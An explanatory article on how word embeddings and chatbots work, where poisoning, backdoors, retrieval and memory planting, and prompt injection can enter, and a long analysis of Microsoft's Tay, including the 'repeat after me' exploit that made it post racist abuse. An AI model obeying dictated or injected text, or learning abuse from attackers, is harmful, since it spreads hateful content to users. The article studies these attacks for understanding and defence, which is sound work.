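# Attacks on word embeddings and chatbots, from Microsoft's Tay to poisoned training data and adversarial prompts

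## How text becomes vectors, and where a chatbot can be attacked

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that is trained on an enormous amount of text and produces its own text piece by piece. Computers work with numbers, so the program has to turn a word, a fact or a document into a vector, which is a list of numbers, before it can use it. These numbers come from text that people have written, and much of it is written by strangers: the web pages that developers collect for training, the documents that a chatbot looks up, and the messages that it answers.

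An attack here is text, or sometimes a file, that someone supplies to make the system behave in a way its developer did not intend. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and took down within a day, after users got it to post abuse. Researchers and pranksters have since found many other attacks, and nearly all of them depend on how the vectors are produced or on where outside text enters the system.

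### Learning a vector for each word

Older language software gave every word an index number, which didn't reflect how similar words were. "Horrible" might be word 3,407 and "terrible" word 8,112, even though they mean nearly the same thing. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, note that this scheme was simple and robust, and that simple models trained on huge amounts of data had outperformed complex models trained on less. A word embedding replaces the index with a vector, typically a few hundred numbers long. An algorithm sets those numbers so that words used in similar ways have vectors close together.

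Word embeddings start from co-occurrence counts, which record how often two words appear near each other in a corpus, the body of text on which developers train a model. Near neighbours usually count for more than distant ones. One common rule, which *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster et al., 2020) describes in its background section, gives each joint appearance a weight of 1/d, where d is the distance between the words. The phrase "terrible winter storm" then adds 1 to the count for "terrible" and "winter" and 1/2 to the count for "terrible" and "storm". Doing this for the whole corpus produces a table with a row and a column for every word. With a vocabulary of a million words, the table has a trillion cells, most of them empty. An embedding is in effect a compressed version of this table.

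Word2vec, a family of methods that Mikolov and his co-workers at Google published in 2013, gets the same information by predicting words, without writing the table down. In one version, the continuous bag-of-words model, the algorithm averages the vectors of the words around a gap (four before and four after worked best) and tries to predict the missing word. The other version, skip-gram, takes one word and predicts its neighbours. After each prediction, the algorithm adjusts the vectors slightly to improve that prediction. Skip-gram favours close neighbours by picking a random reach for each word, between one place and a maximum of, say, ten, so an adjacent word is always within reach but a word ten places away is only about one time in ten.

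Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word, one for its appearances at the centre and one for its appearances as a neighbour. To score a pair, it takes the dot product of the centre word's vector and the neighbour's vector, that is, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Turning the scores into proper probabilities would mean computing one for every word in the vocabulary, anywhere from a hundred thousand to ten million, at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoid this with a shortcut called negative sampling. Suppose "Paris" turns up near "France". The algorithm draws a handful of random words as decoys and adjusts the vectors to increase

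log σ(v′(Paris) · v(France)) + Σ log σ(−v′(decoy) · v(France))

where v is a centre vector, v′ is a neighbour vector, the sum runs over the decoys, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when the real pair has a high dot product and the decoys have low ones. Between 5 and 20 decoys suit a small corpus; for a large one, 2 to 5 can be enough.

Common words need separate handling. "France" appears near "the" far more often than near "Paris", but that pairing carries almost no information because nearly every word appears near "the". So the algorithm discards each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a threshold of about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the text loses roughly 97 per cent of its occurrences. In one test by Mikolov and colleagues on a billion words of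 news, this cut training from 38 minutes to 14 and barely changed accuracy.

That accuracy was measured on analogies. If you take the vector for "King", subtract "Man" and add "Woman", the nearest word vector is that of "Queen". This famous example makes the vectors look slightly better than they are, because the search excludes the words used in the sum. On a test of about 19,500 such questions, skip-gram vectors that Mikolov and colleagues trained on 320 million words got 55 per cent of the questions about meaning right and 59 per cent of those about grammar, with synonyms counted as errors. The vectors do capture real regularities, but the vector for a single word can be quite inaccurate.

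GloVe, the other standard method, does start from the table. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) wanted to explain why vector arithmetic works, and they used "ice" and "steam" as their example. The figures below, which a University of Illinois lecture slide reproduces, give the probability of finding each word near "ice" and near "steam".

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
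| Near "ice" | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| Near "steam" | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

The raw probabilities are hard to read, because "water" is common near both words and "fashion" is rare near both. Dividing each word's probability near "ice" by its probability near "steam" makes the differences clear. The ratio is high for "solid", low for "gas", and close to 1 for "water" and "fashion". According to Stanford NLP, the group behind GloVe, the training objective is to make the dot product of two word vectors equal the logarithm of the words' probability of co-occurrence. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, subtracting the vector for "steam" from the vector for "ice" and taking the dot product with "solid" should give log 8.9, about 2.2. With "fashion" it should give almost zero. This is why differences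 between vectors carry meaning and why sums like the one with "King" work.

Schuster and colleagues restate a result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg about skip-gram with negative sampling. If the vectors could have any number of dimensions, the method would do best by making each dot product equal to the logarithm of the pair's co-occurrence count, less an adjustment for how common the two words are, with negative values set to zero. GloVe looks quite different, but its optimum has almost the same form. In both cases the vectors depend on the counts, so anyone who can add text to the corpus can change the counts and, through them, the vectors. Schuster and colleagues went on to demonstrate this by deliberately editing a corpus.

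### Words that appear together and words that keep the same company

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(y, z) = (y · z) / (‖y‖ × ‖z‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Length makes no difference, so (6, 8) has the same similarity to (4, 3) as (3, 4) does. This suits language because a word ten times as frequent as another may still mean the same thing.

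Two words can be close for different reasons. "Polar" and "bear" often occur side by side, which Schuster and colleagues call first-order proximity. It shows that the words are related, but not that they mean the same thing. "Horrible" and "terrible" rarely occur together, because a writer who has used one seldom needs the other, but they appear near the same words, such as "weather", "film" and "mistake". This is second-order proximity, and linguists have long considered it the better sign that two words have the same meaning.

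Two words can have similar vectors even if they never appear together. Suppose that in a tiny corpus (the counts are invented) "horrible" appears 3 times near "weather" and 4 times near "film", while "terrible" appears 4 times near "weather" and 3 times near "film". The two words never appear near each other, so their direct co-occurrence count is 0, but their rows in the table, (3, 4) and (4, 3), have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

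Learned embeddings mix the two kinds of proximity. GloVe, like skip-gram, learns two vectors for each word, call them w and c, and adds them together at the end. The dot product of the finished vectors for words a and b therefore splits into two parts:

[w(a) · c(b) + c(a) · w(b)] + [w(a) · w(b) + c(a) · c(b)]

The first bracketed term tracks how often a and b appear together. The second seems to track how much their neighbours overlap. Levy and Goldberg conjectured this, and Schuster and colleagues found plenty of evidence for it, but no exact formula that avoids doubtful assumptions. An attacker can therefore move one word closer to another in two ways, by writing sentences that contain both words or by writing sentences that put the first word among the second word's usual neighbours. Shared neighbours also explain a familiar weakness of embeddings, which may place "excellent" and "terrible"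 closer together than a reader would because both appear next to "film".

The vectors have many uses beyond looking up synonyms. Search engines use them to add related terms to a query, and programs that find names of people and companies in text use them to handle words missing from their own, much smaller training data. Developers often download ready-made vectors for these jobs, so one bad vector can cause errors in several unrelated programs.

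### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same one in a sentence about loans and a sentence about rivers. That vector blends both senses, weighted by how often each appears in the corpus. Mikolov and colleagues also noted that word vectors ignore word order and cannot handle idioms. For example, combining the meanings of "Canada" and "Air" does not give the airline Air Canada. They worked around this by detecting frequent phrases and treating each as one word.

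Today's language models compute a new vector, called a contextual embedding, each time a word occurs. The model first looks up one stored vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word), much as word2vec would. Many layers then revise each vector based on the others in the passage, so by the last layers "bank" has a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Schuster and colleagues cite work showing that, on average over many sentences, contextual vectors still form a space with stable relations between words.

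A word's meaning now depends on both the surrounding text and the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training, rather than on one row of a table. An attacker who wants to change that meaning permanently has to change the weights. But the surrounding text has a large effect, and a stranger can often write it. The same models can also produce vectors for whole passages, so software can compare a question with a million stored documents by cosine similarity and return the closest few.

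### Three kinds of chatbot

How much a user's text can affect a chatbot depends on how the chatbot produces its replies. The oldest chatbots follow written rules. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, looked for key words and returned prewritten lines. If a message contained "mother", for example, it might ask the user to say more about their family. A user can get foolish replies from such a program but cannot teach it anything, because only the programmer writes the rules.

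Other chatbots look up stored replies. The software compares the new message with messages on file, now often by cosine similarity between embeddings, and sends the reply attached to the best match. An attacker can do little if employees wrote the file. But some chatbots, such as Jabberwacky, a program from 1988, add new replies from their conversations with the public, so one user's insult can become the answer that the next user gets.

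Generative chatbots compose their replies one token at a time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far, the software picks one, and the process repeats. No programmer has approved the resulting sentence, and possibly nobody has written it before. Every token in the input can affect every token in the output, which makes these chatbots both useful and hard to secure. Many products combine these designs, with a fixed rule for emergencies, a search through company documents and a language model to write the answer.

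### Where an outsider's text gets in

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the most widely used classification of attacks on machine learning. It groups attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker has to control. Applied to a chatbot, it suggests five places to watch for attacks.

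The first and largest opening for an attacker is the training corpus. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need around 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. No company has that much writing of its own, so developers scrape the web, and anyone who can edit a public page has some chance of adding to the corpus. An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset for others to download. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, an entry in a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, covers both new datasets and altered copies of existing ones. Private data is also at risk because companies often hire outside firms to label it, and MITRE D3FEND's *Data* warns that an attacker may alter the labels there.

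Another point of attack is the model file, which holds a trained model's weights. Many companies build on a file that somebody else made. The supplier may have edited the weights directly, trained them on bad data, or tampered with a later round of training; MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* lists all of these. The change may affect only chosen topics, so ordinary checks may miss it. A downloaded file of word vectors carries the same risk. In these attacks, any malicious text has already affected the file before the victim obtains it.

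User feedback is a third point of attack. After the main training run, developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it requires many raters, some of whom may be dishonest. A chatbot may also use online learning, in which it updates from live conversations. Vassilev and colleagues put Tay in that category and call it the first real-world example of a poisoning attack.

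Attackers can use retrieved documents and memory to manipulate a chatbot even if its training was sound. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software fetches documents that seem relevant to a question and gives both to the language model. This lets the developer update the chatbot's knowledge without retraining the model, but an outsider who can edit one of the documents can do the same. Some chatbots also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations. The software inserts these notes into later conversations, so a planted note can reappear weeks later.

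The last part is the prompt, the text the model receives when it is about to answer. A developer usually begins it with standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the software appends whatever the user types. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Prompt injection, in which a model follows untrusted text as if it were an instruction, exploits the same flaw. Fetched documents also go into the prompt, so the attacker need not be the person typing.

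### Poisoning and manipulated input

NIST distinguishes attacks during training from attacks on deployed models, and these openings include both kinds. Vassilev and colleagues define a poisoning attack as one that interferes with a model during training. It is data poisoning if the attacker controls part of the training data and model poisoning if the attacker controls the model's parameters. At deployment, the attacker can only choose the model's inputs. In their glossary, an adversarial example is a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Prompt injection is also a deployment attack, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

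| Where the text enters | Nearest capability in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues | Does the attack change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Training data control | Yes, when the developer next trains |
| Model file | Model control | Yes, before the victim obtains it |
| User feedback | Training data control | Only if the developer trains on it |
| Retrieved documents and memory | Resource control | No |
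| Prompt | Query access | No |

These attacks differ in whom they affect and how hard they are to undo. A poisoned model affects everyone who uses it or any product built on it, and repairing it may require finding the bad data among trillions of tokens and retraining. A manipulated prompt affects one conversation, which the user can close. Attacks through documents and memories fall in between. They don't change the model's weights, but a planted page can mislead every user whose question retrieves it until somebody deletes it.

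MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* describes data poisoning as altering the data or its labels to embed a weakness that may be hard to detect, which a later input containing a trigger activates. This describes a backdoor well, since a backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input, but it is too narrow as a definition of poisoning in general. Vassilev and colleagues also count attacks that make a model worse overall, which the developer's ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal, and attacks that change its answers on a few chosen inputs without a trigger. Backdoors are unusual because they need access both during training, to plant the association, and later, to supply the trigger.

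The same text can reach a chatbot both as training data and as material it retrieves while answering a question. Suppose a web page makes a false claim about a medicine. If a developer's scraper collects the page, it may influence the weights of a later model. If a chatbot's search tool fetches the page to answer a question, it influences only that answer. Whoever wrote the page doesn't need to know which will happen, and filtering the training data doesn't stop the search tool from fetching it.

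How dangerous these attacks are depends on what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none and can only send queries, and gray-box for the cases in between. Researchers use white-box assumptions even for commercial chatbots whose weights are secret, to find out how a defence fares in the worst case. That includes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. A filter that stops all earlier attacks may stop very few of those written after it was introduced.

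## Microsoft's Tay on Twitter, March 2016: what happened and why

Attackers with only black-box access to Tay made it post racist and sexist abuse to a large audience within a day. The order of events is fairly clear, but the cause is much less so, because Microsoft has never said which flaw the attackers used and the common account that Tay learned bigotry from Twitter has less evidence behind it than most retellings suggest.

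### What Microsoft said Tay was for

Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, and people could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that the company had made it to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. Tay was also an experiment, and a spokeswoman said Microsoft would use whatever it learned to inform future products, according to an early news report that security blogger Davi Ottenheimer quotes in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). The same report says that Tay's replies came from public data and that improvisational comedians helped design it.

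Microsoft was vague about how Tay would learn. It promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* records, and that this would make the experience more personal. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its language to particular people.

Microsoft's publicity for Tay fits two quite different designs. In one, the chatbot keeps notes on each person and uses them only with that person, so a troll who types abuse mostly spoils their own conversation. In the other, it learns continuously from everybody's messages, so strangers get the abuse too. Much of the later disagreement about Tay is about which design it had.

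Lee wrote that his team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. People outside the company could see some of the filtering. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay had prepared replies on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, a black man whom New York police put in a chokehold in 2014. It also had a stock answer about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world. So at least part of Tay followed written rules.

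### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on the morning of 23 March 2016. The most detailed timeline of the trolling is in Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the blog of Russell Thomas, then a doctoral candidate in computational social science at George Mason University. Thomas traced much of the trolling to /pol/, a board on the website 4chan where anyone can post anonymously without registering, and where regulars enjoy provoking people they consider respectable.

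The first thread about Tay on /pol/ began at 11:00. For almost six hours users tried whatever came to mind, and Thomas saw no sign that they understood how the chatbot worked. Many of its replies amused them, but he judged that their attempts did it no lasting damage. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would follow the command "repeat after me". At 16:55 somebody posted instructions on /pol/ and showed that they worked.

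Microsoft later called this a coordinated attack, and it was, in the loose sense that many people read the same instructions and followed them. Thomas's timeline shows no sign of a plan made in advance. One person found the trick by accident, and five minutes later it was available to the whole board.

Tay posted too fast for any human team to supervise. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that Tay posted over 96,000 tweets and had over 50,000 followers. Over 16 hours, that is about 6,000 tweets an hour, or 100 a minute. Even if only one tweet in a thousand had been offensive, there would have been about 96 offensive tweets, more than enough to supply the examples for every newspaper article about Tay.

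Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that Tay's tweets denied the Holocaust and used insulting terms for a prominent female game developer. Other tweets praised Hitler, blamed the American government for the attacks of 11 September 2001, or were crudely sexual. Some tweets contradicted one another. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) pointed out that Tay compared feminism to a disease but also professed to love it.

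Just after midnight, Tay signed off with a message about needing sleep. By then the dictation trick had been public for about seven hours if Thomas's 4chan times are Eastern, or about four if they are Pacific; he does not give a time zone. Both figures assume that The Verge's midnight was Eastern time. On Thursday morning, Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets.

### Microsoft's statements and the return on 30 March

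Microsoft explained itself several times in two days, and the explanation changed. In a statement to Business Insider on Thursday, it called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports another statement that day, in which Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

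Lee issued an apology on Friday 25 March. He wrote that some people had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he said, but had critically overlooked this one, and it took full responsibility. Engineers were already working on the vulnerability. He promised not to bring Tay back until Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

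The first statement had described a side effect of learning, but by Friday Lee was describing a single flaw that engineers could fix. He didn't say what the flaw was, though he mentioned that Tay had posted reprehensible images as well as words. Tay could caption photographs that people sent it, so there was more than one way to misuse it.

On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. According to a Guardian report included in *Incident 6* of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then malfunctioned. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and because these tweets mentioned Tay's own username, they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The phrase looks like a stock warning to users who send too many messages, which Tay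 had apparently begun sending to itself. Microsoft took Tay down again and never relaunched it, but released a successor called Zo that December.

### The case that Tay learned from its users

Most people who know of Tay have heard that Twitter taught it to be racist. Ingram described the project as an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and later writers repeated the idea with more confidence. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) states that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a chapter of an online textbook, presents Tay as an example of data poisoning. NIST's classification of attacks treats Tay as the first real-world case.

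There is a good argument that Tay learned from the abuse it received. Microsoft said the chatbot would get smarter by talking to people. After people sent it abuse for hours, it posted abuse too, including in replies where nobody had told it what to write. Microsoft's first statement connected the bad replies with learning. In the apology, Lee added that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". The remark is general, but it would be strange to make it if Tay had learned nothing.

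Chatbots can also learn racism from their users. Thomas quotes a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that his own chatbot had turned casually racist a day or two after he switched it on. He read the logs and found that one particularly hateful user had taught it. He left it running, and some months later it had improved but still said something racist from time to time.

How quickly Tay could learn abuse from users depended on how it stored what it learned. A chatbot that adds users' lines to a file of replies, as Jabberwacky did, can repeat an insult after a single message. A neural network changes more slowly because each new example moves its weights only a little, and a few thousand abusive tweets would normally be a small addition to the text it was trained on. If Tay learned abuse in an afternoon, it more likely did so through a file of replies, though Microsoft never said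 that Tay had one.

The learning account can also be checked against the tweets. If it is right, Tay should have repeated abuse that trolls typed in the afternoon, in recognisable wording, to people who had nothing to do with them, and done so more often as the day went on. In the first version of his post, Thomas wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where it became available for reuse, and that the trolls then reinforced it by talking to the chatbot more. He withdrew the claim in an update because, after some searching, he had found no case in which Tay used dictated text later, only cases in which it repeated the text straight after the command.

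This is the most useful evidence against the learning account, since Thomas was looking for support for his own claim and found none. It isn't decisive, because he was one person searching public tweets over a short period, and Microsoft was deleting the worst of them.

### The case that users dictated the tweets

One simple explanation for Tay's offensive tweets is that it only repeated what users told it to repeat. In the exchange Ottenheimer describes, a user told Tay to repeat after them, and Tay answered that it would do its best. The user then typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. Users often shared a screenshot of only the last tweet and presented it as Tay's own opinion, which Ottenheimer compares to playing back a recording of your own voice and blaming the tape recorder.

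He says he went through tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost all of the objectionable ones. The commands were visible to anyone who opened the full thread, so he advised asking for the thread whenever somebody cited a shocking tweet. That is still good advice for screenshots of chatbots.

Other people who looked at the tweets agreed that users had dictated some of them, but not on how many. The Verge found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed. Business Insider, which Thomas quotes, said this happened in some instances but not all. None of them published a count, and Ottenheimer describes the sample he posted as small and non-random. It is therefore safe to conclude that dictation produced many of the worst tweets, but not that it produced nearly all of them.

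Thomas thought that a developer had written Tay's "repeat after me" command as a rule, probably early in the project, when only engineers were talking to the chatbot and wanted a quick way to test it. He argued that software built for small talk has no particular reason to carry out orders like this one. His guess was reasonable, because the conversational networks of 2016 were generally poor at copying unfamiliar text word for word, whereas a modern language model will repeat a sentence on request without any special rule.

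A reader then pointed out that older chatbots worked similarly. Their developers wrote rules in AIML, a markup language that pairs a pattern in the user's message with a reply, which can include whatever the user typed after the pattern. Thomas found "repeat after me" among the rules of ALICE, a well-known open-source AIML chatbot. In another post, quoted by Ottenheimer, he concluded that Tay used ALICE or something like it and that Microsoft's quality checks had failed to remove the old rule.

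Ottenheimer called this scientific proof. Thomas was more careful and noted in his earlier post that he had no access to Tay's code, its test results or Microsoft's procedures. The match with ALICE makes a leftover rule more likely, but it doesn't show that Tay contained ALICE's rules. Thomas also noticed that Lee admitted in his apology to insufficient preparation for an attack, but not to shipping a hidden feature. The apology is compatible with a forgotten command, which would be a vulnerability that nobody prepared for, but Lee confirmed neither the command nor its origin.

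Ottenheimer calls the command a backdoor, though he says he is using the word liberally. No attacker planted the command, as one would a backdoor in the strict sense. If Thomas is right, Tay's developers wrote the rule and forgot about it, and the public found it.

### The case that the corpus was toxic before launch

In *TayAndYou* (2016), a machine-learning blogger who writes as Smerity argues that Tay's training data was full of unpleasant tweets, that many of its notorious replies came directly from that data, and that Tay may not have done any online learning at all. If so, the trolls exposed a problem that was already in Tay when Microsoft released it.

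Smerity's best evidence is a witty reply from Tay that duplicated a tweet from February, a month earlier, so trolls couldn't have taught it to Tay on 23 March. He thought that most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, would turn out to be near-exact repeats of earlier tweets.

A chatbot can produce such repeats in at least two ways. Smerity speculated that Tay was a recurrent neural network, which reads and writes text one piece at a time, and that it had overfitted, meaning that it had memorised examples instead of learning general patterns. He compared it with a conversational model that Google's researchers had trained on film and television subtitles. When they asked that model about the purpose of existence, it answered with what amounted to a line from a film, and the press treated the answer as an opinion.

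The other possibility is that Tay looked up stored replies, like the retrieval chatbots in the previous section. That would explain exact repeats at least as well. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's post, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, wrote that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Nobody has verified that claim.

The corpus account also explains why Tay went wrong so quickly and inconsistently. Under this account, Tay didn't need time to learn, and a large collection of tweets by different people will contain opposite opinions on almost every subject. MIT Technology Review likewise asserted that the training set consisted of nasty tweets.

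Neither MIT Technology Review nor Smerity had seen the training set. Microsoft said that the data had been "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" but, as New America complains, never described it more specifically than as public data. The repeated text in Smerity's example is witty and harmless, so it shows where some of Tay's replies came from but not that the source was full of abuse. The example also doesn't rule out online learning, since a chatbot could start with old tweets and add new ones as it went along. Smerity says only that it was entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after launch.

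### Replies that nobody dictated

The replies that users did not dictate are the best test of these accounts. In the most famous one, a user asked in the middle of an ordinary conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, whom it described as the inventor of atheism. Thomas recovered the thread from Google's cache and confirmed that "repeat after me" did not appear in it. Dictation therefore can't explain everything Tay said, although it may explain most of the worst tweets.

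Thomas read the reply as a sentence pattern filled with associated words. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have said that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. This fits the previous section's account of co-occurrence. "Hitler", "atheism" and "totalitarianism" appear together in many online arguments about religion, so a system could connect them without trolls teaching it to. But a day of messages about Hitler might also have strengthened the connection, and we can't tell from a single reply which happened.

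The reporter from MIT Technology Review got an offensive reply on the Wednesday with little provocation. Another user had asked Tay to summarise an encyclopaedia article, and the reporter replied that Tay probably couldn't, since it had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry or Taylor Swift. Tay answered both of them with a crude line about Swift and sexual violence. The software had evidently taken Swift's name from the message or stored it from earlier. The rest of the line could have come from the corpus or another user.

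When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". The answer is appalling, but the same words would be a harmless reply to a question about a rumour, and a chatbot with little grasp of context could have taken them from anywhere. Smerity recommended filtering the replies for swearing and removing tweets about Hitler from the training data, but those measures would not necessarily have stopped this reply. A canned answer to any message containing words such as "Holocaust" would have worked better here, a suggestion that MIT Technology Review attributes to the technology analyst Azeem Azhar.

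Tay's contradictions are a little more evidence that trolls were not steadily changing what it said to everyone. If they had been, its replies should have become more like theirs over time. The Verge found that the words "Bruce Jenner", the former name of the athlete Caitlyn Jenner, drew a warm tribute on one occasion and an insult to her as a transgender woman on another, and that users had dictated neither. The tweet in which Tay declared its love for feminism, which IBTimes UK reproduces, is dated 24 March, so it came late in the run, after hours of trolling. Such a tweet would be unlikely if the trolls had successfully indoctrinated Tay by then, though it is only one tweet and the user's message may have influenced it.

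Most likely, dictation produced many of the worst tweets, possibly most of them, and the training text and Tay's poor handling of context produced most of the rest. All the published tweets can be explained without assuming that Tay learned abuse from one group of users and repeated it to another, though it may have done so. Someone with the right records could quickly find out.

### The records that would settle the matter

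| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every tweet, with the message it answered and the time | The share of offensive tweets that users dictated, and whether undictated abuse grew during the day |
| The component that produced each reply | Whether a written rule, a stored reply or a trained model was responsible |
| Copies of the model and any file of replies, from launch and from shutdown | Whether users had changed anything |
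| The training corpus and the filters applied to it | How many replies repeated old text, and how much abuse the cleaning had missed |
| The code change that fixed the vulnerability | What the vulnerability was |

Copies of the software from launch and from shutdown would be the most decisive evidence. If they were identical, Tay did not learn from its users in any way that could have affected its replies to strangers. If they differed, an engineer could ask both copies the Gervais question and compare the answers.

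With a complete archive of Tay's tweets and the messages they answered, an outsider could count the tweets that users had dictated, but couldn't determine how Tay had composed the others. Because Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets, later accounts depend heavily on cached pages and screenshots. Trolls took many of those screenshots, and they picked tweets that made Tay appear to be speaking for itself.

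### What XiaoIce can and cannot show

Microsoft had been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* reports that some coverage of Tay called XiaoIce the nicer or kinder of the two. People told XiaoIce about lost jobs and broken hearts, and many said they loved it. Lee put its users at 40 million. Two days earlier, Fortune had given a figure of 15 million for the social network Weibo, so the two figures may count different things.

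Lee wrote that Microsoft's good experience with XiaoIce led it to wonder whether a similar chatbot would be as captivating in a radically different culture. Tay was the first attempt to find out. The outcome does not necessarily mean that Chinese users were kind and American users were not.

The comparison can't support that conclusion because XiaoIce and Tay differed in language, platforms and training text, and probably also in their filters and written rules. With only two chatbots and so many differences, we can't tell which difference mattered. New America notes that XiaoIce operated in a setting where free speech is more restricted, which could have discouraged users from posting abuse or made abuse disappear before journalists saw it. Microsoft hasn't said whether XiaoIce would have obeyed "repeat after me", which would be the most useful thing to know. If it did obey and nobody abused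 the command, the users or the setting protected it. If it had no such command, it may have lacked Tay's flaw.

XiaoIce does at least show that Microsoft could run a chatbot for millions of people without a public disaster on the scale of Tay, so letting the public talk to a chatbot doesn't inevitably lead to scandal. XiaoIce also helps explain Microsoft's confidence. The company had a lot of experience with a friendly audience, but its user studies and stress tests don't seem to have included a crowd that was looking for weaknesses and sharing what it found.

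### Why MITRE files the case as poisoning

Security specialists mostly know Tay through MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which lists the case as "Tay Poisoning". The title goes back to the catalogue's predecessor, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in 2020. VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* already mentions "the Microsoft Tay poisoning" as one of the matrix's case studies, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* says that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay in working on the matrix. A glossary by the Australian academic Yee Wei Law dates the matrix's renaming to ATLAS to 2021.

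MITRE names 4chan users as the attackers and Microsoft as the reporter, and it classes the case as a real incident, unlike the many entries that describe researchers' exercises. It breaks the attack into four steps:

1. The attackers reached Tay through ordinary Twitter messages.
2. Tay used its conversations as training data, and the attackers coordinated to exploit this feedback loop.
3. By repeatedly sending racist and offensive language, and by using the "repeat after me" function, they skewed Tay's dataset towards such language.
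4. Tay's algorithms began to learn to generate abuse, which it then repeated unprompted to innocent users.

If all four steps happened, users poisoned Tay by NIST's definition, because they changed the training data of a chatbot that learned online. Tay had no hidden trigger of the kind MITRE D3FEND describes, but NIST's definition doesn't require one.

The problem is MITRE's third step, which treats dictation as a method of poisoning, a claim that Thomas made and then withdrew. Repeating a sentence on command doesn't by itself add it to the bot's data or model. MITRE also files this step under persistence, which covers techniques that keep an attacker's foothold in a system and often leave behind altered data or an altered model. A dictated tweet embarrasses Microsoft, but it may leave nothing in the software once the company deletes it. The fourth step depends on the third, and MITRE gives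 no example of a dictated phrase that later reached an innocent user.

The best defence of the label is that Microsoft is listed as the reporter and helped to create the original matrix. The company had the logs, and it may have told MITRE things it never made public. But the sources listed with the case are all public: Lee's apology, two incident databases and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Lee wrote in the apology that people exploited a vulnerability, but not that they changed what Tay had learned.

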